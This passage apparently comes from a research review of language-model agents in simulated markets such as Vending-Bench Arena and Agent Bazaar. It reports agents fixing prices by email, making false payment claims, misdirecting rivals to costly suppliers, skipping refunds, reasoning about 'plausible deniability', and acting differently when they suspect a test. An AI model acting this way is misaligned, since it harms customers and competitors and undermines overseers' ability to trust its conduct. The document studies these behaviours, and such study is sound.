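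Simulated customers are an obvious weak point, so El and Zou tested them in two ways. They showed people 925 pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 56.2 per cent of cases, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. El and Zou also repeated the training with customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements again became more common, but false election claims did not increase on average and harmful advice on social media became slightly rarer.

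Neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product. One trained model's pitch claimed that a case was silicone. A real buyer who finds that it is not can return it or leave a bad review, so a model trained on long-run sales would lose reward for the claim. Training on clicks or immediate purchases would omit this penalty, as this experiment does. The models learned to win customers from a competitor without doing anything to the competitor, so any harm fell on the customers.

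### Firms that can go bankrupt

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market where, unlike in these games, a firm can go out of business. Five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm pays 1 per unit and 2 a day in overhead. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each compares a set number of firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves for good. If the five firms split the customers evenly, each sells about 6 units a day and has to charge at least 1.33 to break even, so firms can fail even at prices well above the cost of a unit.

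The researchers first ran frozen models with customers who compared three firms each.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until most had failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times its unit cost. Karten and colleagues describe the price cutting as a race to the bottom in which each firm reacts to the others' prices. It looks like predatory pricing from the outside, but they report no evidence that any firm cut prices to eliminate rivals. The outcome still counts as monopolizing because the surviving firm ended up with the market.

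Telling some firms to hold a stable price above cost helped when customers compared few firms. When each customer compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even when all five were given that instruction. Better-informed customers reward the lowest price more strongly, as in the simulated national economy.

The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-weight model, to keep the market stable. They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that compares the outcomes of whole games and penalizes the model for drifting too far from its untrained version. The model played against frozen copies of the untrained model. The researchers rewarded it for the health of the market rather than for its own profit alone, and they gradually reduced the number of firms instructed to hold prices. The share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent during training, and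 prices settled near 2.00. Among firms not instructed to hold prices, survival rose from 0 to 68 per cent.

To compare models, Karten and colleagues average four measures into a score between 0 and 1. Their trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. The best other open model, which is 45 times larger, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60, and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. The trained model's lead is unsurprising, because only it was trained on the goals that the score measures. It is more informative that size had no clear relation to score among the models without this training. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, and a model with 405 billion weights scored 0.18.

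The score has a serious gap because it doesn't measure what customers pay. It covers bankruptcies, price swings, fraud detection, firms' profits and how often the market survives, which it uses as its measure of welfare. Five firms in a steady cartel would do well on most of these measures. A price of 2.00 is 50 per cent above the 1.33 needed to cover the firms' costs, so customers paid for some of the stability.

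A separate used-car market tests fraud. One model runs several fake sellers that describe poor cars as good ones, and it replaces any seller whose reputation falls too far. The designers wrote this deception into the game, so the experiment does not show whether models learn to deceive. Training the buyers raised the share of fake sellers they detected from 88 to 92 per cent. Without that training, when nine of the twelve sellers were fake, the fake sellers took 10 to 17 per cent of revenue.

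No study here reports a trained language model attacking a rival or shutting one out, but none gave the model much incentive to do so. None rewarded a language model for its own profit in a market where its rivals could fail. Only Agent Bazaar has bankruptcies, and it rewarded its trained model for preventing them.

That experiment might turn out differently from the pricing game, where the models rarely tried the price war that would have been profitable. In Agent Bazaar, untrained firms already cut prices until competitors collapsed, and the survivor then charged a monopoly price, so GRPO would have plenty of such episodes to reinforce. Whether it reinforced them would depend on the firm's losses and discount factor, as in the earlier price-war example, and also on its chance of being the survivor.

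## Language models running rival vending businesses

Firms in Agent Bazaar competed by cutting prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, rival firms can also write to each other, trade goods and send money, so an agent has many more ways to help or harm a competitor. Each firm is a vending machine run by a language model with fixed weights, so profit is used to score the model but not to train it.

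### From one machine to a shared location

The Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a single-agent test in which language models order stock, set prices and pay daily fees for one simulated machine. Each step is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

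Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 and one simulated year and ranks it by its final bank balance. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark describes the additions as real-world messiness, such as suppliers that try to exploit the agent and late deliveries. Suppliers can also go out of business, and customers ask for refunds.

The Arena puts several of these businesses, usually four, at one location, where they compete for the same customers. The rules come from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), which Petersson co-wrote. Each agent sets its own prices, buys from outside suppliers and can see its competitors' prices and stock. It can also send them money, products and emails that only the named recipient receives. Each agent is scored on its own profit over the year, so it gains from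 a rival's loss only if the rival's customers switch to it.

Agents pay $2 a day to operate, and the program closes a business after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. An agent with $500 that never sold anything would last about 260 days. A competitor that drove it out of business by undercutting its prices would then have about 105 days left to recover the cost. If the agent had just spent $450 of its money on stock it couldn't sell, it would last only about 35 days. A price war could therefore ruin a rival quickly only if the rival's money was tied up in stock.

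### What the agents were told

Li and colleagues report that the agents had instructions to run their business profitably, and that these instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion. The researchers searched the archived instructions, in which 52 of the 58 files were machine-readable, and found no words related to either.

That search would not catch an instruction that demands profit above everything without mentioning lies. Its result is therefore compatible with the full headline of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, about an earlier round, which adds the words "At All Costs". The email study does not compare harsher and milder wordings, so it can't show how much of the conduct comes from the instruction.

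### Sorting 2,583 emails

Li and colleagues collected all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs. Thirteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI took part, and 79 agents each ran a business for up to a year. On average, an agent wrote to a competitor about once every eleven days.

An email counts as misaligned if it threatens the recipient, proposes explicit terms for fixing prices or dividing customers, signals such coordination without stating terms, manipulates the recipient, or makes a false factual claim. A proposal counts even if the recipient ignores it. Agents may raise, cut or match prices on their own initiative and pool orders to reach a supplier's minimum without being flagged.

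This definition suits a study of communication, but it leaves out much of what this report covers. Under it, an agent that silently undercut a competitor until the competitor went bankrupt would not be counted as having done anything wrong.

The sorting had three stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each email with the names of the models removed and assigned it to a category.
2. A language model listed the checkable claims in the email, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's log. If an email said that the sender had paid $40 and the log showed no payment, it became a false claim, whatever the first stage had decided.
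3. Another pass read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, looking for signs that it meant to deceive or collude.

The first two stages marked 325 emails as misaligned, or 12.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 to 16.6. These emails appeared in all 20 runs and came from 59 of the 79 agents. False claims made up about 65 per cent of them and collusion about 21 per cent. The rest were manipulation or threats.

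The researchers repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI, which gave 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. All three judges agreed on only 192 emails, or 7.4 per cent of the total. To check the judge against human judgement, one author labelled 50 emails. The published accuracy figures are consistent with the author flagging seven emails and the judge flagging four of those seven, plus one that the author didn't flag. The true rate may therefore be higher than 12.6 per cent, but seven positive cases are too few to show by how much.

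### Lies or bad bookkeeping

Most of the false claims are about past events, including 137 about payments and 70 about deliveries of goods to another agent. These could be lies, since an agent that pretends to have paid gets free goods, or mistakes by an agent that has lost track of months of transactions.

The reasoning summaries contain little evidence of deliberate lying. The primary judge could read the summaries for 131 emails with false claims and found an intention to deceive in none of them, while the two other judges found it in four and five. Of 87 other emails, flagged mostly for collusion and manipulation, 33 showed intent. These counts are minimums because the summaries omit some of the model's reasoning. The judge also found 69 emails that looked harmless although the sender's reasoning showed that it knew it was misleading the recipient.

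The agents could have avoided most of the errors about payments. A banking tool lists recent transactions, and in 73 per cent of the false payment claims the sender had read that list within the previous simulated day. No tool records deliveries between agents, so a false claim about a delivery suggests poor notes or dishonesty, and the data don't show which.

Agents kept 57 per cent of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in ordinary emails. This is evidence against explaining the misaligned behaviour as confusion, since a confused agent would presumably keep fewer promises. However, the comparison includes only 58 promises from misaligned emails, and some of those may have been part of a price-fixing deal, which the agent had a reason to honour.

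Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, Petersson and Harper Jung take a stronger view in a separate paper that draws on the same simulations. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct, such as unpaid refunds and price-fixing, "was not an accident" and that agents did it deliberately to maximize profit. This is a fair description of those two kinds of misconduct, because the agents wrote down their reasons, but not of the false claims in the emails, which were more common.

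### Low stock, falling sales and the other side's conduct

Li and colleagues tested five conditions that might make misaligned emails more likely, and they express each result as an odds ratio. If 12.6 per cent of emails are misaligned, the odds are 0.126 / 0.874 = 0.144. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises the odds to 0.228, or 18.6 per cent of emails.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
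| Sender's stock is in the lowest quarter | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Sender's revenue has fallen over three days | 0.85 | 0.28 to 2.45 |
| Recipient recently sent a misaligned email | 1.65 | 1.25 to 2.18 |
| Each further 30 days of the year | 0.895 | 0.836 to 0.959 |
| Sender and recipient come from the same company | 1.12 | 0.74 to 1.68 |

The first row, on low stock, is this study's closest parallel to the scarcity experiments with apples, but the association depends on how the emails are labeled. The odds ratio for low stock falls to 1.36 with the Google judge's labels and 1.31 with the OpenAI judge's, and neither is statistically distinguishable from 1. If only emails that all three judges flagged count as misaligned, the ratio is 1.10, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.70. The association still holds under a majority vote among the judges and several changes of statistical method.

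The disagreement seems to come from the manipulation category. Low stock had almost no association with false claims (1.07) or with collusion and threats (0.86), but a very large one with manipulation (8.61, with an interval from 2.6 to 39). Manipulation has the loosest definition of the categories, and the judges disagreed about it most. The finding about scarcity therefore depends on a few dozen emails that one judge considered manipulative and others often did not.

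Li and colleagues consider two explanations for the pattern, that agents short of stock mislead others to get supplies, or that they are too busy to check their facts. Carelessness should produce more false claims, and those did not increase. If the pattern is real, the breakdown fits the first explanation better, although the researchers present it as exploratory.

Falling revenue had no detectable effect. But the researchers could measure the trend for only 196 emails, and the interval includes a more than twofold increase in the odds, so they could have missed a real effect.

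The strongest finding is that an agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same competitor, even compared with its own usual behaviour (1.42). Some of this may reflect the subject of the conversation, since a counter-offer to a price-fixing proposal is itself price-fixing. Li and colleagues reply that the agent could always have refused, which the classification records as pro-competitive. The result matters for anyone who tests a commercial agent alone, because an agent that is honest with honest partners may behave differently with dishonest ones.

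The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email fell over the year, by a factor of 0.895 per month, to about a quarter of their starting level. The researchers had expected a rise, because agents tend to lose coherence over long runs and because players who know a game is about to end have less to lose by cheating. The decline also appears within individual agents, so it can't be explained entirely by the worst agents going bankrupt. Agents may test each other early on and then settle into a routine.

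### Stronger models and their emails

Rates ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent of emails across models, but the ranking is unreliable because some models sent as few as 21 emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also acted as judge, had the highest rate, so it evidently did not judge its own emails leniently. Rates differed far more between versions of one company's models than between the companies' averages.

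Li and colleagues measured each model's capability by its profit when it ran a machine alone. The correlation between capability and the rate of misaligned emails was close to zero (−0.07), and stronger models did not aim such emails at weaker ones. Only twelve models had both scores, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. In the apple games, agents with larger networks attacked more because attacking was a skill that small networks could not learn. Writing a misleading email requires no such skill, which may be why capability made no visible difference here.

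Competition lowered the models' average profit from $3,076 when they ran alone to $1,447 in the Arena. Nine of the twelve models earned less with rivals, and some of the strongest had the largest drops.

### The three-dollar water cartel

Andon Labs' reports describe individual runs in more detail, but the company chooses which episodes to publish, so they show what can happen without establishing how often it does. In the best-known run, Claude Opus 4.6 operated a vending machine beside others run by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 wrote to a competitor that it was already coordinating prices with another agent to avoid "a race to the bottom", and proposed charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water.

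Li and colleagues reproduce a similar email to Gemini 3 Pro, in which Opus 4.6 also offers to share supplier contacts. The step seemed ordinary to Opus 4.6, whose reasoning summary shows that it planned to order stock and contact the competitor about pricing before checking its bank balance. The price of water did rise to $3, and Opus 4.6 took credit for it.

The agents explicitly colluded in writing, at their customers' expense. Unlike the simulated sellers in the pricing research, which never communicated with each other, these agents left evidence that a regulator could use.

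Opus 4.6 also targeted its competitors. According to Inc., it kept its cheap suppliers secret from them. Futurism reports that it directed them to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied doing so. It sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals who had run short. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when the machine run by OpenAI's model ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its price for them by 75 per cent.

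Misdirecting a rival to an expensive supplier can harm it as much as a price war would, and takes only an email. In a solo run, GPT-5.1 once bought soda at $2.40 a can. A seller that paid that much and charged the cartel's price of $2.50 would make 10 cents a can and need to sell 20 a day to cover the operating fee. At a hypothetical supplier price of $1.00, two cans a day would be enough. The deception is a form of exclusion because it keeps rivals from cheap supplies, but the reports don't show that any competitor failed because of it.

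The Kit Kat price rise is different because it exploited a shortage that Opus 4.6 had not caused. Many human shopkeepers would do the same, and under the email study's rules it would count as ordinary competition.

### A competitor as a dependent customer

Later Claude models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that the company found no deception of the kind seen before. The model also earned less.

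Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, partly reversed that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which the model considered supplying a competitor with goods. It reasoned that it could profit by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" and could dictate the competitor's prices.

This plan comes closest to monopolizing of anything published about the Arena. A competitor that supplies all of a rival's stock can charge it more, cut it off or tell it what prices to set. But the plan would have kept the rival in business. A wholesaler gains when its rival keeps buying, much as the farmers in Fruit Market needed someone to trade with, whereas an attacker in the apple-gathering game gains from a rival's absence. Andon Labs quotes the plan but does not report what happened to it.

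Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In 24 runs of other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large.

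The model's written reasoning about misconduct is inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm. Another possibility is that the model learned a firmer rule against fraud because writers condemn fraud more uniformly than price-fixing.

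None of this made Fable 5 successful. It finished the Arena behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### The July contest and the wrong score

On 24 July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed, summarizing an article by RuntimeWire, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The agents knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

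Several reports name the wrong winner. RuntimeWire's headline says Opus 5 colluded "to win", and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard shows that this figure is Opus 5's average over five solo runs with one machine. GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest itself. The mistake matters because it implies that collusion was a winning strategy.

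According to Vending Times, the collusion began when the agents learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. This was defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and customers benefited from the lower price.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, since it saw no clear penalty. The saving was small, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5 per cent of its balance in the July round.

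### What a rival costs

Comparing the solo and Arena balances gives a rough estimate of how much an agent could gain if its competitors disappeared. The table uses the July round and the next one, from September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the September round.

| Model | Round | Arena balance | Balance alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
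| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | about $7,400 | $9,619 | about $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | about $7,000 | $11,182 | about $4,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10,530 | $14,428 | $3,898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $8,094 | $9,235 | $1,141 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $7,930 | $10,537 | $2,607 |

If three agents split the sales that one would make alone, each balance would be about two thirds lower. The actual balances were 12 to 37 per cent lower, so either the shared location has more customers or an agent alone misses many sales. If the locations are similar, removing both rivals on the first day would have been worth about $1,100 to $4,200. No agent could remove them that early, and a rival with cash in the bank might hold out for most of the year. Trying to drive competitors out of business would therefore have been a poor strategy in the Arena, which may be one reason the published reports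 describe so much collusion and so little predatory pricing.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in the September round. The three models did not collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The suppliers were simulated, and the designers had programmed some of them to cheat.

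### Agents that suspect a test

How a model behaves in the Arena may depend on whether it believes anyone is affected. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 also showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation. A critic could therefore discount the misconduct, because an agent that lies to a character in a game might not lie to a real supplier. In the survival simulation, by contrast, GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was playing a game.

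新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Claude Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested hurt its performance in the solo test. The model recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that every product has a price elasticity and a reference price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and ranked twelfth.

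Its suspicion was partly correct, since the rules do include suppliers that cheat. The case makes both good and bad behaviour in such a test harder to interpret. A model that declines to fix prices because it thinks an examiner is reading its emails may act differently in a shop where it thinks nobody is reading them.

### Skill and concentration

An agent can also end up with most of a market by being better at business. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 retailers, each run by a different language model. The retailers bid against each other for limited stock, then set prices and write advertising slogans. Buyers are more likely to notice a shop if its slogan suits their tastes, and they buy from the cheapest shop they notice. Each game lasts six rounds, and each model starts with 22,500 units of money.

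Average profits over ten runs were very uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 36,600 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26,100, together just over half of the total. Most of the others stayed near break-even. Qwen3 30B never submitted a valid bid and earned nothing. Model size explained little of the difference, since Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, earned more than any other open model, including one with 300 billion.

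The rules would allow hoarding. The two cheapest products have a base price of 50 and a supply of 200 units each, so at that price any retailer could buy all of one for 10,000, less than half its starting money, and leave the others with none. Bidding among 20 retailers would probably push the price well above the base, but a determined buyer could still try. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.86 for inventory efficiency, against 0.94 for the best of the 20 models, which doesn't suggest that it was hoarding. Its advantage more likely came from bidding well while many competitors bid badly. As in the trading economy with houses, a lopsided result doesn't prove that anyone shut out a rival.

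*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to run a vending business even without competitors. It gives one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days, and bases customer demand on a real vending company's sales records. Deliveries take three days, goods expire, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

They compared five language models with a fixed rule that needs no AI. The rule estimates demand for each product from the last 30 days, sets a stock level that balances lost sales against waste, refills the machines weekly and tries small price changes. It ended with net assets of about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, with an average of 309,000. The other four models fell short in every run:

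- GLM-5.3-Flash: 148,000 yuan
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 134,000 yuan
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 103,000 yuan
- Kimi K3: 92,000 yuan

The losses came from poor stock control. Machines run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 were empty on a quarter of site-days. In one run, DeepSeek's agent paid for a visit to add only four items. Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that nobody was buying and ordered 80 more. This hurt only Kimi K3's own business and left no competitor short of stock, although it resembled hoarding.

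In *AutoVend*, the best model outperforms the worst by more than three to one, with no rivals to deceive and no cartel to join. Differences of a few thousand dollars between Arena competitors could come from the same kind of skill, so an agent's profit is weak evidence of whether its misconduct paid. Including an agent in the Arena that follows a fixed, honest rule would show how much an agent gives up by staying honest.

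### Shops with real customers

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The instructions stated that the model owned a vending machine, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic described the business as coming close to working but failing in odd ways.

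By August 2025 the arrangement had spread to seven vending machines in the offices of different AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests through the office chat system. Humans did the physical work for a fee.

Customers did more harm to these shops than the shops did to them. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal hosted a kiosk with one agent as shopkeeper and another as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the agents began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and were financially ruined. An agent that tries to please everyone who writes to it is unlikely to become a ruthless monopolist, although the models in these shops were older than those in the 2026 Arena rounds.

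Performance has since improved, at least according to the operator. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that six months after it began, the Anthropic machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he now doubts humans could do much better. He also said that agents are running real businesses in which they hire staff and manage supply chains. He sells this technology, and the interview includes no financial accounts to support his claims. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an aggregated news page, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. A price war also requires giving up money now for a later gain, though Mona's loss harmed nobody.

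The office machines were in different companies' buildings, so their agents did not compete for customers and had no neighbouring rival to undercut, supply or mislead.

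## Which conditions of the experiments hold for commercial agents

There is little evidence from real businesses, so forecasts of how commercial agents will treat rivals depend mostly on simulations and on how closely a real business resembles them. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | What is scarce | Harm an agent can do | Cost to the agent | Whose gain counts | Do weights change? | What emerged |
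|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-gathering game | Apples, if regrowth is slow | Remove the rival for a time | A few steps of picking | Its own | Yes | Attack |
| Commons game | Apples, which can run out | Remove rivals, guard a region | A few steps of picking | Its own | Yes | Attack, exclusion |
| Simulated economies | Materials, fruit or shoppers | Block paths with houses, undercut | Labour or margin | Its own | Yes | Trade, price-cutting |
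| Pricing algorithms | Customers | Undercut | Margin, and the rival's response | Its own | Yes, until learning stops | Collusion by learned habit |
| Survival simulation | Energy | Kill a neighbour | None stated | No reward or stated goal | No | Attack by some models, sharing by others |
| Language models trained in markets | Coins or customers | Claim every coin, lie, undercut | Margin, or nothing for a lie | Its own, except in Agent Bazaar | Yes, in training | Greed, deception, price-matching |
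| Vending-Bench Arena | Customers, sometimes stock | Undercut, mislead, overcharge | Margin, or one email | Its own, as a score | No | Collusion, deception |

Agents attacked rivals outright only in the apple games and the survival simulation, where one or two actions removed a rival and the attacker could immediately use the freed apples or energy. Where agents competed mainly on price, rivals left slowly or not at all, and agents mostly undercut them or stopped competing with them. Agents attacked both while their weights were being updated and while their weights were fixed, so freezing a model does not rule out attacks.

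### Five conditions for harm

Five conditions recur in the cases where agents harmed their rivals:

1. One party's use takes the resource from another. Gathering agents fired less when apples were plentiful.
2. Exclusion is cheap. In the commons game, an early leader kept its advantage only on maps where each region had a single entrance to guard.
3. The reward goes to the individual alone. When agents in the orchard shared enough of their reward, they stopped stripping it.
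4. The agent is patient. Gathering agents that gave more weight to later apples attacked more.
5. No penalty follows. The beam cost its user only time. When Wu's agents could lose reputation by firing at a well-regarded neighbour, the group became more peaceful.

Researchers varied each of these conditions in at least one experiment, but nearly always in games where agents collect apples, so it is less certain how much they matter in a market. Patience encouraged attacks in Gathering but helped two sellers keep prices high.

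### Three commercial agents

The conditions apply differently to three kinds of commercial agent. The first is a pricing bot that adjusts its policy using the profits it earns in a live market. The second is a frozen language-model seller, like those in the Arena, which works from earlier training and an instruction. The third is a language model whose owner trains it further on its sales results.

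| Condition | Pricing bot that learns on the job | Frozen language-model seller | Language model trained on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals share a limited resource | Yes, customers | Yes, customers and supplies | Yes, customers and supplies |
| Cheap means of exclusion | Price only | Price, emails, supply deals | Price, emails, supply deals |
| Reward to the individual alone | Yes | Only through the instruction | Yes |
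| Patience | Set by the designer, often short | No fixed value | Depends on how long sales count |
| No penalty | Mostly, since fines come late | Depends on what it expects | Depends on what the owner deducts |

#### The pricing bot

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, attribute the effectiveness of learning algorithms in pricing to their ability to train on live market data while they make decisions. These algorithms are the commercial agents most similar to the 2017 agents, and they have the same kind of reward. But they can act against competitors only through price, and they discount future profit by the pricing period, not by the day. Suppose a bot changes its price every hour and has the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used. A profit one day away then counts for less than a third of an immediate one, and a profit one week away for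 less than a thousandth. Such a bot could learn to respond to a price cut within hours, but it would give almost no weight to the gains from driving out a competitor over several months. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would value a profit one month away at almost half of an immediate one.

Even a patient bot would have too little practice. The Gathering agents trained for 40,000 episodes, while a shop may see a handful of competitors close in its lifetime. Chance can also interfere with learning. In a simulated trading market, Tran and Yu found that Q-learners gave up aggressive orders after random price movements made them look bad. The traders ended up 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, although neither would have reacted if the other had traded harder. A bot that tried a price war in a noisy market might likewise abandon it after a few bad weeks. A firm can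 avoid both problems by training the bot in a simulator first, but the bot then learns whatever the simulator rewards.

Rival firms' bots usually learn from separate data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that separate learning raised the learners' combined market power and profits in the simulated national economy.

Companies are fined for price-fixing years after the conduct, too late for a bot to connect the fine with a price it set. A monitor could penalize the bot sooner. Schlechtinger and colleagues had three learning agents play a version of rock, paper, scissors modified to resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that the agents' choices passed through recognizable stages and propose using such stages to detect situations that might lead to collusion. The idea is sensible, but a three-move game provides little evidence about whether the stages would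 be visible in real price data.

#### The frozen seller

A frozen seller can act in the widest range of ways, and its behavior is the least tied to reward. It pursues profit because its instructions mention profit, and different instructions could add other goals. It can also take a penalty into account without having received one, because its training data describes laws and fines. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 seemed able to identify a legal boundary and then work around it while the profit incentive remained. The same model skipped refunds because it identified no clear penalty. This agent's behavior therefore depends on whether it predicts that anyone will notice.

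Real markets have penalties that the Arena lacks. Li and colleagues explain that competitors who agree to fix prices break American and European competition law even if nobody carries out the plan. The three-dollar water cartel would have been illegal between real firms. Authorities also inspect real businesses, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that businesses run by agents are passing government labour inspections. But an agent can pass such an inspection and still fix prices by email, since a labour inspector has no reason to read its messages to competitors.

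#### The model trained on sales

All five conditions can hold for a model trained on its sales. The owner decides how strongly they hold, for instance by choosing whether to subtract refunds and legal costs from the reward. The length of the training period also limits what the model can learn. In Tran and Yu's 16-period games, profit in the last period counted for about a fifth as much as profit in the first. Few real competitors would go bankrupt within a span like that.

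A change in the prompt may override what a model learned in training. When Tran and Yu added a price to the prompt of their trained models, 12 of the 19 policies tested held that price instead of the learned one. These models were very small, and larger ones may be less affected. Still, an owner who checks a trained model under one instruction cannot assume that it will act the same way when a manager adds a line about a competitor's prices.

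A model's behavior also depends on the rivals it meets in training. The agents that Tran and Yu trained against a cheating rival sometimes enforced high prices when they met copies of themselves. The same could happen if two competing shops bought the same trained model from one supplier, even if neither shop asked for high prices.

### When ruining a competitor pays a seller

Even if all five conditions hold, the attacker must also gain from the attack. In Gathering, an agent did not benefit from attacking when there were more apples than it could collect alone, no matter how patient it was. Leibo and colleagues call such settings "paradisiacal". A seller is in the same position when its market has more customers than it can serve.

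Suppose two sellers share a market of D customers a day, and each can serve at most K. If the rival leaves, the survivor's daily sales rise by

min(K, D) − min(K, D/2)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With invented figures, let K be 60 and the profit per sale $1. To drive its rival out, a seller charges only its cost for 30 days and so gives up all its normal profit for that time.

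| Customers per day | Sales with a rival | Sales alone | Profit given up | Days alone to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | $600 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 60 | $900 | 30 |
| 90 | 45 | 60 | $1,350 | 90 |
| 120 | 60 | 60 | $1,800 | Never |

At 120 customers a day, both sellers already sell all they can, so the survivor gains nothing from the extra customers at the old price. Stock limits sales as K does, so an agent that can't keep its own shelves full, like several in *AutoVend*, gains little from a competitor's customers.

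Unlike an apple-picker, whose apples are always worth one point, a seller can change its price. In the last row, 120 people now want 60 items. If the survivor can raise its price by 50 cents and still sell all 60, it earns $30 more a day and recovers its $1,800 in 60 days. Limited capacity therefore removes the motive only if something else, such as a price cap or the threat of a new competitor, keeps the price down.

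Among commercial agents, those selling software and other digital goods are most like a Gathering agent when apples are scarce. They have almost no limit on capacity, so they gain a departing rival's customers however large the market is. Their cost per extra customer is also close to zero, so they can charge very little for a long time without losing money on each sale.

The number of sellers also matters. If five sellers share the 60 daily customers, each sells 12 a day. Driving one out raises the others' sales to 15, so a seller that loses $360 in profit on a price war needs 120 days to earn it back. The other three remaining sellers get the same increase at no cost.

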